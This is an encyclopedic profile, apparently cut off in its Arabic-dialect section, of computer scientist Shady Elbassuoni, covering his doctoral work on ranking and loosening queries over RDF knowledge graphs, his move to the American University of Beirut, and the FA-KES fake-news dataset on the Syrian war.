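# Shady Elbassuoni's career from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics to the American University of Beirut

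## Posts, collaborators and teaching

Shady Elbassuoni is a computer scientist and associate professor at the American University of Beirut (AUB). They earned a doctorate in Germany in 2012 for research on searching large collections of facts. In Beirut they have also worked on Arabic text, on reporting about the Syrian war and on the fairness of rankings in online job markets.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. Each fact is called a triple because it has a subject, a predicate and an object: "Ingrid Bergman" (subject) "acted in" (predicate) "Casablanca" (object). With enough triples, a program can follow the links from one fact to the next. *Deep Answers for Naturally Asked Questions on the Web of Data* (Yahya, Berberich and colleagues, 2012), which Elbassuoni co-wrote, uses a quiz question as its example: which female actor played in Casablanca and has a husband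 who is a writer born in Rome? To answer it, the program needs five triples: one linking the actor to the film, one linking her to her husband, one linking him to Rome, and two more for "female actor" and "writer". Bergman fits, since she married Roberto Rossellini, who came from Rome. But most people would call Rossellini a film director, and if the graph has no triple that lists him as a writer, an exact search will miss her.

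A search can also return too many matches, some of them wrong. Ranking addresses this by giving each item a score and listing the best first. The items are answers to a query in the doctoral work and people in the later work on job platforms, where someone ranked low can miss out on work.

### From Saarbrücken to Beirut

Elbassuoni moved to Saarbrücken in about 2006, based on the doctoral thesis, *Effective Searching of RDF Knowledge Bases* (Elbassuoni, 2012), which dates the move to six years earlier. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is the web standard for writing facts as triples, and the thesis uses "RDF knowledge base" to mean a knowledge graph. Elbassuoni admits in the thesis to having known little at the time of the move about information retrieval, the study of how to find and rank material that answers a query. A class taught by Gerhard Weikum sparked Elbassuoni's interest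 in the field, and Weikum became Elbassuoni's adviser. Maya Ramanath, the co-adviser, started many of the ideas in the thesis and, by Elbassuoni's account, was particularly determined about submission deadlines.

Elbassuoni's first research, with Julia Luxenburger, was on personalised web search, which adjusts results to the user and the task at hand. None of it went into the thesis, but Elbassuoni writes there that they are still proud of it and that it taught them how to do research.

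Microsoft Research in Cambridge and the International Max Planck Research School, a graduate programme, funded Elbassuoni's doctorate. Elbassuoni also interned at Yahoo! Research in Barcelona with Roi Blanco and Hugo Zaragoza. A 2011 paper with Blanco on keyword search over RDF graphs probably came out of that internship.

The doctoral examination took place on 6 February 2012. Jens Dittrich chaired the committee. Weikum, Ramanath and Wolfgang Nejdl reviewed the thesis, and Ralf Schenkel, who had by then written four papers with Elbassuoni, served as assessor. The final text is dated 21 February.

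Elbassuoni's doctorate was a Dr.-Ing., a German doctorate in engineering, from Saarland University. The American University of Beirut (AUB) lists it as "PhD; Max-Planck Institut" in its 2014 *Faculty list* and as "PhD, Max Planck Institute" in its current *Faculty List*, for 2025–26. These entries cannot be literally right, because Max Planck institutes do not award doctorates; their doctoral students take the degree at a university. The confusion probably comes from the thesis's title page, which names the university as the body granting the degree and then, under the candidate's name, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where Elbassuoni did the work. AUB's lists generally name one institution per degree, and it is not always a university. The 2025–26 list, for example, gives Brigham and Women's Hospital for another teacher's PhD. The entry for Elbassuoni is therefore best read as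 naming the place of work instead of the university.

Elbassuoni's career between Saarbrücken and Beirut has to be inferred from the affiliations on papers. These date a move only roughly, since a paper goes to press weeks or months before the conference, and authors sometimes list the place where they did the work instead of their current one. In April 2012, Yahya and colleagues still listed Elbassuoni at the Max Planck institute. In July, *Natural Language Questions for the Web of Data* (Yahya, Berberich and colleagues, 2012) gave a Qatar affiliation. This was probably the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), because Elbassuoni's next set of co-authors came largely from there.

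Elbassuoni was affiliated with the American University of Beirut (AUB) by May 2013. *Practical Extraction of Disaster-Relevant Information from Social Media* (Imran, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2013) lists that affiliation and an AUB e-mail address under Elbassuoni's name. The paper's footnote about work done at QCRI refers to the first author, Muhammad Imran, not Elbassuoni. A companion paper won a best paper award in May 2013 at ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis response. In chato.cl's *Best paper award @ ISCRAM 2013* (2013), co-author Carlos Castillo congratulates Elbassuoni of "Beirut University".

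The American University of Beirut's *Faculty list* (2012), which covers 2012–13, does not include Elbassuoni. Together with the May 2013 paper, this suggests that Elbassuoni arrived after AUB compiled the list and before the paper went to press, most likely during the 2012–13 academic year. The exact month is unknown. If the affiliations were up to date, the stay in Qatar lasted a year at most.

Elbassuoni was an assistant professor of computer science in 2014–15, and the American University of Beirut's *Faculty List* (2020) still gives that rank for 2020–21. The university's *Department of Computer Science* page for 2024–25 lists them as an associate professor. The catalogues do not give the year of the promotion. The 2025–26 faculty list adds "Tenure Appointment" to the rank.

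In 2025–26 the American University of Beirut's Department of Computer Science had three full professors and two associate professors, Elbassuoni and Maurice Khabbaz. Two of the full professors, Wassim El-Hajj and Fatima Abu Salem, are among Elbassuoni's most frequent co-authors.

### Papers and co-authors

The computer science bibliography dblp lists 48 conference and workshop papers and 14 journal articles by Shady Elbassuoni, plus the thesis and a preprint of a paper that also appeared at a workshop. The low share of journal articles is normal in computer science, where much of the serious work is published at conferences. As of 22 November 2025, the latest entries were from 2024.

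Elbassuoni had published 16 papers by the end of 2012. Three more followed in 2013, but only one in each of the next two years, soon after the move to Beirut. Output peaked in 2019 and 2020, with 17 papers, and 12 more appeared over the next four years.

Apart from the thesis, Elbassuoni has published nothing alone. The people they have written with most often are these:

| Co-author | Joint papers | Years |
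|---|---|---|
| Gerhard Weikum | 14 | 2008–2013 |
| Sihem Amer-Yahia | 12 | 2015–2023 |
| Maya Ramanath | 9 | 2008–2012 |
| Wassim El-Hajj | 6 | 2014–2024 |
| Chadi Helwe | 6 | 2017–2020 |
| Fatima Abu Salem | 5 | 2019–2021 |

Weikum co-wrote 13 of Elbassuoni's 16 papers up to 2012, including all nine with Ramanath. The three exceptions are the paper with Blanco and two with Schenkel, Katja Hose and Steffen Metzger. The last joint paper with Weikum, on answering questions from linked data, came out in 2013, when Elbassuoni was already in Beirut. In 2019 Elbassuoni wrote another paper with Hose, a contact from the Saarbrücken group who had helped translate the thesis's abstract and summary into German. That paper is about finding passages of text that support the facts in a knowledge graph.

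Amer-Yahia began co-writing papers with Elbassuoni two years after Weikum stopped. Amer-Yahia and Elbassuoni's first two papers together, in 2015 and 2016, are about getting reliable ratings from crowds of online contributors, and three later ones are about putting together travel packages for individuals and groups. The fairness of rankings became the collaboration's main subject in 2019.

Elbassuoni's work with the other three, El-Hajj, Abu Salem and Helwe, dates from his years in Beirut. El-Hajj became chair of the computer science department in September 2013, according to the American University of Beirut's *Wassim El Hajj* page, and their joint work is nearly all on Arabic text. The papers with Abu Salem cover the Syrian war and its casualties, and the archives of Lebanese newspapers. Helwe was a student co-author, and their six joint papers range from Arabic to hospital diagnoses and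 eye scans. Of Elbassuoni's 62 papers, 42 have at least one of Weikum, Amer-Yahia, El-Hajj, Helwe and Abu Salem as a co-author.

A few papers apply machine learning to food and medical images: estimating calories from a photograph (2017), finding a boundary line in eye scans (2020) and sorting pictures of food by how heavily processed it is (2022). Elbassuoni's one-off projects include a tool for mapping the places in literary texts, a study of how to detect bots from how they move through a website, and a method for sharing bandwidth in optical networks.

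### Teaching

There is much less evidence about Elbassuoni's teaching than about their research. *Faculty Courses*, an undated and unsigned list that apparently belongs to AUB Mediterraneo, the university's campus in Cyprus, assigns Elbassuoni two courses, Algorithms and Data Structures and Software Engineering. Both are standard in an undergraduate computing degree, and neither is close to Elbassuoni's research. The list is probably from 2025 or later, because it gives Abu Salem's rank as full professor, and they were still an associate professor in AUB's 2024–25 catalogue. Elbassuoni is one of eight people marked as AUB staff, so the Beirut department seems to be lending teachers to the new campus. The list also includes El-Hajj, as rector.

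The department in Beirut offers a bachelor's and a master's degree. Master's students can take 21 credits and write a thesis, take 27 credits and do a project, or take 30 credits of courses. Thesis students would be the obvious research co-authors. Several of Elbassuoni's papers from the Beirut years have two names, with Elbassuoni's second, which in computer science often means a student and a supervisor. This is weak evidence, because Elbassuoni wrote one of these papers with Hoda Baytiyeh, whom AUB already employed as an assistant professor of education in 2012–13, before Elbassuoni was on its list.

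"Web-Enhanced Computer Science Course: College Students' Experiences" appeared in 2021 in a journal on information technology in education. It is the only paper in the list about how students experience a computing course. A "web-enhanced" course usually meets in a classroom and adds online material or activities.

The other publication on education, "Making Ethics at Home in Global CS Education: Provoking Stories from the Souths", came out in 2024 in the *ACM Journal on Computing and Sustainable Societies*. It has 13 authors, with Marisol Wong-Villacres first and Elbassuoni seventh. None of the others is a regular collaborator of Elbassuoni's. In 2019, the year of the first papers on fairness in job markets, Elbassuoni and four co-authors published an article on ethical challenges in the future of work.

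## Doctoral research on searching knowledge graphs

Exact search can return too many answers or too few, and Elbassuoni addresses both problems in the thesis. A query for every thriller and its director returns more answers than anyone would read. In the film data Elbassuoni used, a query for Academy Award-winning films produced in Australia returns only one. Elbassuoni handles the first problem by ranking the results, and the second by loosening the query and ranking the extra results.

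Part of this already existed in Saarbrücken. Weikum, Ramanath and three colleagues had described NAGA, a search engine for knowledge graphs, in 2008. Elbassuoni was not an author of that paper, but the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *NAGA* page lists them among the project's seven members, and in the thesis Elbassuoni calls NAGA the closest work to their own. NAGA ranked only exact matches, so it could help when a query returned too many answers but not when it returned too few.

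### A query about Australian actors

One worked example in the thesis asks for Australian actors and their films. Written as a triple-pattern query, a search made of triples with some parts left as variables, it has two lines:

```
?a bornIn Australia
?a actedIn ?m
```

The names with question marks are variables. Because ?a appears in both lines, it must stand for the same person in both. An answer is therefore a pair of facts, such as Mel Gibson's birth in Australia and his role in *Braveheart*.

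Some information, such as a film's plot, does not fit into triples. Elbassuoni therefore attaches to each triple a snippet of text from its sources and lets the user add keywords to any line of the query. A user can add "dead people" to the second line to search for Australian actors in films related to dead people.

The example gives each fact a witness count, the number of sources that contain it. It also counts how many of the sources for each film role contain each keyword:

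| Actor and film | Sources for the birth | Sources for the role | With "dead" | With "people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel Gibson, *Braveheart* | 40 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Nicole Kidman, *The Others* | 30 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Heath Ledger, *Brokeback Mountain* | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Russell Crowe, *Gladiator* | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Three actors with no birth in Australia listed | – | 110 | 5 | 62 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 20 | 100 |

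The numbers are only for illustration, and the facts seem to be too. Of the four actors, only Ledger was actually born in Australia. Gibson was born in New York State, Kidman in Hawaii and Crowe in New Zealand. A high witness count means that many sources repeat a statement, but the statement may still be false.

### How the ranking works

The ranking model, first published in 2009, uses statistical language models. These are probability distributions computed from counts, and have little in common with the large language models behind chatbots. Each line of the query, $q_i$, gets a distribution over the triples that match it:

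$$P(t_i|q_i) = \frac{c(t_i)}{\sum_{t \in \hat{q}_i} c(t)}$$

Here $c(t)$ is the witness count of triple $t$, and $\hat{q}_i$ is the set of triples that match the line. A triple that does not match gets zero. Gibson's birth gets 40/100, or 0.4, and the role in *Braveheart* gets 40/200, or 0.2.

The probability of a whole answer $T$ is the product over the lines of the query:

$$P(T|Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i|q_i)$$

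That gives Gibson 0.08, Kidman 0.03, and Ledger and Crowe 0.01 each.

With keywords, each word $w_j$ gets a distribution of its own, and the model multiplies these together:

$$P(t_i|q_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(t_i|q_i,w_j), \qquad P(t_i|q_i,w_j) = \frac{c(t_i;w_j)}{\sum_{t \in \hat{q}_i} c(t;w_j)}$$

Half of the sources containing "dead" are about Kidman's role in *The Others*, a ghost story. Kidman's answer now scores 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.012 and Gibson's 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Kidman moves into first place. Ledger and Crowe drop to zero, because no source for either role contains "dead".

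A zero for one missing word is harsh, so Elbassuoni smooths the estimate by mixing in the ordinary witness counts:

$$P(t_i|q_i,w_j) = \alpha\frac{c(t_i;w_j)}{\sum_{t \in \hat{q}_i} c(t;w_j)} + (1-\alpha)\frac{c(t_i)}{\sum_{t \in \hat{q}_i} c(t)}$$

The thesis omits smoothing from the worked example for simplicity, but including it can change the ranking. With α at 0.5, Gibson ranks first again, scoring 0.0135 to Kidman's 0.0081. Kidman leads only if α is above roughly 0.86. The keywords' effect on the ranking therefore depends heavily on a setting that the user never sees.

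The formal basis for the ranking is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To use it, Elbassuoni gives every result a language model as well. A result $R$ contains a single tuple (here, a pair of facts), so its model would put probability 1 on that tuple and 0 on all others. Mixing in a background distribution $C$ over all tuples removes the zeros:

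$$P(T|R) = \beta\frac{c(T,R)}{|R|} + (1-\beta)P(T|C)$$

The fraction is 1 for the result's own tuple and 0 for the rest, and β sets the mix. The score of a result is its divergence from the query, and the smallest divergence comes first:

$$S(Q,R) = KL(Q||R) = \sum_{i=1}^{|KB|^n} P(T_i|Q)\log\frac{P(T_i|Q)}{P(T_i|R)}$$

The sum runs over every possible tuple of $n$ triples in the knowledge graph $KB$. For a two-line query on 600,000 triples, that is 360 billion tuples. Fortunately most of the sum makes no difference to the order. One part depends only on the query, and the background contributes the same amount for every result. What is left is the one tuple $T_R$ that the result actually contains:

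$$S(Q,R) \propto -P(T_R|Q)\log\left(1+\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)P(T_R|C)}\right)$$

If the background gives all tuples the same probability, the logarithm is a constant too, and

$$S(Q,R) \propto -P(T_R|Q)$$

Here ∝ means "gives the same order as" rather than strict proportionality, because some of the dropped terms are added constants. Ranking by divergence is therefore the same as ranking by $P(T_R|Q)$, the number already worked out for Gibson and the others.

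For a plain query, every exact match has the same denominators, so the model simply ranks matches by the product of their witness counts. The fuller model matters more with smoothing or altered versions of the query, because it then adds up shares from different lists.

### Testing the ranking

Elbassuoni tested the model on about 600,000 triples from part of the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) and about 700,000 from LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue their books. The test used 24 plain queries and 24 with keywords, two-thirds of them about films. For each query, Elbassuoni pooled the top ten answers from four methods and showed them in random order to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Seven workers rated each answer on a six-point scale.

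Besides NAGA, the competing methods were Web Object Retrieval, which ranks single entities by the words attached to them, and BANKS, which ranks groups of linked facts by the weights of their links and nodes. The measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for good answers near the top and divides the total by that of the ideal order, so the best possible score is 1.

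| Data and queries | Elbassuoni's model | Web Object Retrieval | BANKS | NAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, plain | 0.880 | 0.751 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Books, plain | 0.876 | 0.787 | 0.721 | 0.869 |
| Films, keywords | 0.884 | 0.722 | 0.782 | 0.776 |
| Books, keywords | 0.853 | 0.835 | 0.690 | 0.782 |

Elbassuoni's model comes first in every row, but the evidence is stronger for some leads than for others. Its lead over BANKS on plain queries is statistically significant (p = 0.004 for films and 0.013 for books), but its lead over Web Object Retrieval on plain book queries misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.078). Elbassuoni reports no significance test against NAGA, and the difference between 0.876 and 0.869 on eight queries is negligible. NAGA also could not use keywords or loosen a query, so its lower scores elsewhere may be due more to those missing features than to its ranking formula.

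The witness counts are the weak point. Each fact appeared only once in the data, so Elbassuoni had no sources to count. He instead searched for the subject and object of each triple on a major search engine and used the number of hits. But a page that mentions Gibson and Australia may not mention where Gibson was born. On the query for thrillers, both NAGA and the new model ranked *Murder!*, an early Alfred Hitchcock film, second, between *Batman Begins* and *Spider-Man 3*, probably because so many pages contain both "murder" and "Hitchcock". The raters still gave it 4 out of 5.

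Elbassuoni also suggests scaling down a fact's witness count when the fact may be wrong. In the example, a sentence says that George Clooney was nominated for one Academy Award and won another, and a program could easily extract the wrong award as the one he won. The experiments did not test this idea. All the triples came from the same kind of parsing, so Elbassuoni treated them as equally reliable.

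### Loosening the query

The simplest way to get more answers is to replace a fixed part of the query with a variable, so that "won an Academy Award" becomes "won anything". The thesis starts with this method, then develops a more selective one, published in 2011, that looks for close substitutes.

The program treats two things as similar if they have similar connections in the graph. For Woody Allen, it collects the things linked to him (*Manhattan*, *Match Point*) and also the pairs of link and thing (directed *Manhattan*). The pairs distinguish winning an Academy Award from being nominated for one, since both link to the same award. For a relation such as "directed", the program collects all the subjects, all the objects and all the subject–object pairs. It turns each collection into a statistical language model, smoothed as before, and takes a weighted average of the models for each entity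 or relation.

The distance between two entities or two relations is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their models $P$ and $Q$:

$$JS(P||Q) = KL(P||M) + KL(Q||M), \qquad M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The usual definition puts a factor of one half before each KL term, and Elbassuoni appears to have left these factors out of the thesis by accident. With them, and with logarithms to base 2, the distance lies between 0 and 1, the range given in the thesis.

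For "directed", the nearest substitutes are "acted in" (at a distance of 0.413), "created" (0.418) and "produced" (0.438). For "Thriller", they are "Crime" (0.466), "Horror" (0.468), "Action" (0.477) and "Mystery" (0.495). A term can also be replaced with a variable, whose distance is calculated by comparing the term with a mixture of everything else in the graph. This distance is 0.472 for "directed" and 0.503 for "Thriller". The program discards any substitute further away than the variable, because it would be a worse replacement than "anything at all".

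The distance of an altered query is the sum of the distances of its substitutions. If a line ends up with only variables, the program can drop it, as long as the remaining lines still connect.

The sums can rank alternatives oddly. For a question about thrillers and their directors, the closest alternative is thrillers and their actors, while crime films and their directors come fourth. Someone who asked for directors might well prefer the crime films, but the distances depend on how the graph is connected and don't account for which part of the question the user cares about.

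Elbassuoni offers two ways to combine the results. In incremental mode, all the answers to the original query come first, then all the answers to its closest alternative, and so on. In batch mode, the program ranks everything together. Each line's probability becomes a weighted sum over the original line, $q_i^0$, and its alternatives:

$$P(t_i|q_i) = \lambda_0P(t_i|q_i^0) + \lambda_1P(t_i|q_i^1) + \dots + \lambda_{m_i}P(t_i|q_i^{m_i})$$

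$$\lambda_j = \frac{1-\delta(q_i,q_i^j)}{\sum_{j=0}^{m_i}(1-\delta(q_i,q_i^j))}$$

Here δ is the distance from the original. For "directed", the original line gets 31% of the weight, "acted in" 18% and the variable 16%. Because the weight is spread fairly evenly, a well-documented answer to an altered query can rank above a poorly documented answer to the original.

### Testing the substitutes

Elbassuoni tested this on the same film and book data in three stages, with six raters for each item. In the first stage, raters scored the top five substitutes for each of 87 entities and 15 relations from 0 to 2. The average was 1.23 for entities and 0.86 for relations. Substitutes that ranked ahead of the variable averaged about 1.29 in both groups, while those behind it averaged 1.01 for entities and 0.78 for relations, which supports the cut-off.

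In the second stage, the altered versions of 80 queries received an average rating of 1.89 out of 3. The correlations between distance and rating were −0.251 for entities, −0.431 for relations and −0.119 for whole queries. Elbassuoni describes these correlations as strong, but for whole queries distance accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the ratings.

The third stage was about the final answers, for 80 plain queries and 30 with keywords. The baseline was Elbassuoni's own simpler method of replacing things with variables. The scores are again NDCG:

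| Data and queries | Incremental | Batch | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, plain | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.838 |
| Books, plain | 0.920 | 0.868 | 0.799 |
| Films, keywords | 0.755 | 0.841 | 0.623 |
| Books, keywords | 0.640 | 0.757 | 0.566 |

Both modes beat the baseline throughout. The largest gains were 34% for books and 35% for films, in batch mode with keywords. (The text of the thesis gives 21% for films, but that is the figure for incremental mode.) A query for books tagged "Film" with the keywords "civil war" shows why batch mode did better here. Batch mode's top three results were *Gone with the Wind*, *For Whom the Bell Tolls* and *Cold Mountain*. Incremental mode ranked *Brave New World* second and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* third. Both have been filmed, but neither is about a civil war. Incremental mode placed them ahead of better keyword matches because their tag, "Made into Movie/tv",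 was a close substitute for "Film".

Tests of this size can show that raters preferred one ordering to another on the same queries, and the differences for keyword queries are large enough to take seriously. The tests are much weaker evidence about real use, because the research team made up the queries and the raters judged answers to questions they had not asked. The data was also smaller and cleaner than DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia that already had a billion triples and a good deal of noise. The third stage compared the new method only with Elbassuoni's earlier one, so the results do not show whether the new method beats other researchers' ways of loosening a query.

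### Speed, keyword search and variety

Ranking every possible answer is slow when the user wants only the first ten. Elbassuoni adapted an existing algorithm that reads the best-scoring triples first and stops once no unseen combination could enter the top ten. For plain film queries, it cut the average time for ten answers from 91 seconds to 1.6. With keywords, the gain was smaller, from 80 seconds to 46. It was slower in one setting, book queries with keywords and incremental loosening, where it took 13.9 seconds instead of 5.9.

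Few people want to write triple patterns, so Elbassuoni and Blanco also developed a search method that takes only keywords. It estimates which relation each word refers to. For example, "comedy" appears mostly in facts about genre, so those facts get a higher score. On 30 queries, judged by 13 computer scientists, the method scored 0.817 for the top ten results, against 0.647 for BANKS and 0.368 for a version that ignored relations. For the query "anthony quinn war", the version that ignored relations returned the fact that Anthony Quinn and Warly Ceriani were both actors, because the software had shortened "Warly" to "war".

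Elbassuoni used an existing technique, Maximal Marginal Relevance, to stop near-duplicates from filling the top ranks. It picks each new result by balancing relevance with difference from the results already chosen. A search for Tom Hanks then returns a spouse, a birth date and an award as well as films. The only evidence for this part is hand-picked examples. Elbassuoni explains that people disagree about how much relevance they would give up for variety, and that a proper test would have needed many more queries and judges.

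### Later work in Beirut

Elbassuoni returned to the subject at AUB. In the 2017 paper *Top-k Keyword Search over Wikipedia-based RDF Knowledge Graphs*, Yoghourdjian, Elbassuoni and colleagues developed a new way to score groups of linked facts for keyword queries.

A year later, *Effective searching of RDF knowledge graphs* (Arnaout and Elbassuoni, 2018) presented a broader framework. It has almost the same title as the thesis and addresses almost the same problem, triple-pattern queries that return too many or too few results. It again covers ranking results, loosening queries and adding variety to the results. The main change is that Arnaout and Elbassuoni base the ranking on statistical machine translation. In search, such models typically estimate how likely a result is to "translate" into the query, so a result can score well without containing the query's exact terms.

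In the final chapter of his thesis, Elbassuoni named questions in ordinary language as a promising next step, which he pursued in his 2012 papers with Yahya. Those systems had to work out which triple patterns a sentence expressed. Large language models can now write such a query directly, or compose an answer from facts fetched from the graph by a program. But even a well-written query fails if the graph lacks a triple it needs, as in the Rossellini example.

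## Arabic text and reporting on the Syrian war

Facts must be turned into triples before anyone can search them in a knowledge graph. In Beirut, much of Elbassuoni's work has dealt with the earlier step of extracting facts from ordinary text, and with whether that text is true.

Elbassuoni's first papers of this kind were the two from 2013 with Muhammad Imran, Carlos Castillo, Fernando Diaz and Patrick Meier. Their aim was to take messages that people post on social media during disasters and extract "information nuggets", a term from one of the titles, that could help people responding to the disaster.

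### Labelling articles about the war

Elbassuoni later worked on war reporting with four colleagues at AUB. Their paper *FA-KES* (Abu Salem, Al Feel et al., 2019) presented 804 English-language news articles about incidents in the Syrian war, each labeled true or fake. The articles come from 15 outlets, including Reuters, the Syrian state agency SANA, the opposition's Etilaf and Russia's Sputnik.

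Most earlier collections of fake news covered American politics, entertainment or satire, and many took their verdicts from fact-checking websites. The team knew of no such site for Syria, so they used the Violations Documentation Center (VDC), a non-governmental organisation registered in Switzerland whose field reporters record deaths in the war. Each record gives one victim's name, sex and age group, whether they were a civilian, when, where and how they died, and who was responsible.

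The team first worked out what each article claimed. Three paid online workers read each article and answered eight questions about the date, the place, the numbers of civilians, children, women and non-civilians killed, the cause of death and whom the article blamed. Workers had to pass a quiz, and the platform removed anyone whose accuracy on hidden check questions fell below 70%. Their agreement ranged from 0.50 for the number of children killed to 1 for the month and year, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team took the majority answer, and a graduate student among the authors then checked every article.

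Next, the team looked for the same incident in the VDC records. They grouped individual deaths with the same date, place, cause and culprit into events. For each article, they collected every event in the same place within four days of the reported date and picked the one closest to the article on cause, culprit and the four death counts. They did not require the cause and culprit to match, because false reports often misstate them.

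They then described each article by how far it was from its event. Cause and culprit each got 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement. For each of the four death counts, the difference was

$$x = \frac{|n_{\text{article}} - n_{\text{VDC}}|}{n_{\text{VDC}}}$$

Finally, a clustering program split the articles into two groups based on how they differed from the VDC records. The team labeled the 426 articles (53%) in the group closer to the records true and the other 378 (47%) fake. They chose the four-day window because it produced the cleanest split.

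Two of their examples show how this works:

| | SANA on Aleppo | Closest VDC event | Daily Sabah on Manbij | Closest VDC event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 5 | 6 | 85 | 69 |
| Children killed | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Culprit | Unknown | Unknown | US-led coalition | US-led coalition |
| Cause | Chemical attack | Shooting | Air strike | Air strike |
| Label | Fake | | True | |

SANA's civilian count is off by 17%, and the count in *Daily Sabah*, a Turkish newspaper, is off by 23%. The SANA article was classified as fake because of the cause of death.

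The *Daily Sabah* example also shows how much the first step simplifies. The extracted claim combines two of the several death tolls in the article. Its figure of 85 comes from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, while its figure of 11 children comes from a separate count of 56 civilians by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights. The claim also lists 0 women, although the article gives no number for them and cites an ISIS-linked agency that said most of the dead were women and children.

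### How errors reach the labels

The SANA label may well be wrong. Fighting in Aleppo was heavy in August 2016, so a shooting that killed six people may be unrelated to the gas shells that killed five. If the VDC missed the chemical attack, the program would compare the article with a different incident and treat the mismatch as evidence that the article is fake.

The method can also label false articles as accurate. The program always picks the event that fits the article best, so a false report from a place with many deaths has a good chance of being matched to a similar event. Even with a window of one day, the average article had nearly 20 candidate events. If the VDC blamed the wrong side for an attack, an article that made the same mistake would also count as accurate.

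These errors matter most if they affect one side more than the other. Over 70% of the articles from pro-government outlets were labeled fake, compared with under 30% from anti-government outlets and about half from neutral ones. Abu Salem and colleagues suggest that pro-government outlets were denying war crimes. That is plausible, but less complete VDC coverage of attacks on government-held areas would produce the same pattern, and the labels are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

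Some details of the calculation are also unclear. The formula divides by the VDC's count, which is zero for at least one category in both examples, and the authors do not explain how they handled this. They write that they excluded articles with no matching event, yet they report 804 articles both before and after matching. If the cluster values follow the order in which they list the features, the two clusters differ most on combatant deaths (0 against 1) and barely on cause of death (0.001 against 0.03). This is odd, since they stress that fake articles often change the weapon or the culprit. They may have listed the features in the wrong order.

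As a check, a co-author with expertise in media studies labelled 50 articles separately and disagreed with the program on 14. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.43, which the team calls weak. But the expert was judging the outlet's reputation and how well the article named its sources, so the comparison did not test whether the program had the facts right. One disputed article cited a monitoring group in reporting that the death toll from a bombing raid on Aleppo had risen to 76. The program labelled it fake because its numbers were higher than the VDC's, although the cause and culprit matched.

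Most people would call that a disagreement about numbers, not fake news. The first public version of the data, *Dataset for fake news and articles detection* (2019), uses 0 for "fake" and 1 for "credible". In practice, 0 means that an article differs a lot from the VDC event chosen for it, which doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

### Learning from 804 articles

Checking an article against casualty records takes a lot of work and is impossible where no records exist, so the team wanted a program that could judge articles without them. In *Meta-learning for fake news detection surrounding the Syrian war* (2021), Abu Salem, Elbassuoni and four co-authors used FA-KES to train such a program.

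Meta-learning here means training a model so that it can later learn a new task from a few examples. The team used a method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which, as *A novel few-shot learning based multi-modality fusion model for COVID-19 rumor detection* explains, searches for good starting values for a model's parameters. In its standard form, MAML starts from shared values θ and takes a small step to reduce the error $L_i$ on each practice task $i$:

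$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here α is the step size. MAML then adjusts θ to minimize the total error after these steps, $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$. The best θ may not do well on any task at first, but it can adapt quickly, which is useful with only 804 articles.

The team also gave the models features designed for coverage of the war, including how subjective, sensational or sectarian an article was, how clearly it attributed its claims, and whether it agreed with other articles from the same "media camp". These features were important predictors. MAML performed best, but the baselines it outperformed were trained only on the text, without the extra features, so the gap cannot be credited to meta-learning alone.

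The imbalance in the labels is a bigger problem. A program that called every pro-government article fake and every anti-government article true would be right about more than 70% of those articles without checking any facts. Features such as sectarian tone could help a model do nearly the same. A good score on FA-KES therefore does not prove that a model can tell a false report from a true one by the same outlet.

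In *Innovative multi objective optimization based automatic fake news detection*, Barut, Yildirim and colleagues (2025) tested a method that evolves combinations of words. They used several data sets, one of which appears to be FA-KES, and report high success, especially on small data sets. But the method uses only which words an article contains, so on the Syrian articles it too could be picking up an outlet's style.

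The accuracy of newer detectors of fake news in Arabic depends heavily on the data. *ArabFake* (2026) describes a model with 94% accuracy on one Arabic data set and 73% on another, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how it would perform on a new conflict. *Hybrid deep learning models for fake news detection* describes a model that classified a true story about scorpions and mosquitoes "invading" Arizona as fake, but classified it correctly when the researchers changed the verb to "spreading". The model also classified a false denial of military operations as true, apparently because the denial sounded official.

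In a Paris talk, *Data Centric Fake News Detection During Armed Conflicts*, Elbassuoni (2024) argued that a one-size-fits-all detector is not adequate in wartime. The approach starts with a knowledge graph of casualties, uses it to build a labelled data set and then applies meta-learning. The publications came in a slightly different order, as Elbassuoni, Abu Salem and three others presented an RDF system for managing data on conflict casualties in November 2021, two years after FA-KES. Because the system stores the records as triples, they can be searched with the triple-pattern queries from Elbassuoni's doctoral work. Elbassuoni had also co-written a 2020 paper on TAGWAR, a collection of text annotated for tagging war incidents. Software that learned to tag incidents well could do the reading that paid workers did for FA-KES.

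### Arabic and its dialects

Elbassuoni worked mostly with El-Hajj on assessing the credibility of Arabic text. They and their co-authors published collections of Arabic text for credibility research in 2016, a system for judging Arabic tweets in 2017 and a study of Arabic blogs in 2019. The blog study used co-learning, in which models usually start from a small labelled set and label more examples for each other. Elbassuoni and Helwe also used co-learning to find names in Arabic text.

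Much Arabic software was trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing, but people speak, and often post online, in dialects with different words and grammar. *DiaLex* (Abdul-Mageed, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for word embeddings in Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Syrian and Tunisian Arabic. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Elbassuoni had co-written a similar test for Standard Arabic in 2017.

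Native speakers wrote the 3,070 word pairs in DiaLex by hand, trying to choose common words that differ from Standard Arabic. The pairs cover six relations: male and female, singular and plural, singular and dual (the form for two of something), opposites, adjectives and their comparatives, and verbal nouns and past-tense verbs.

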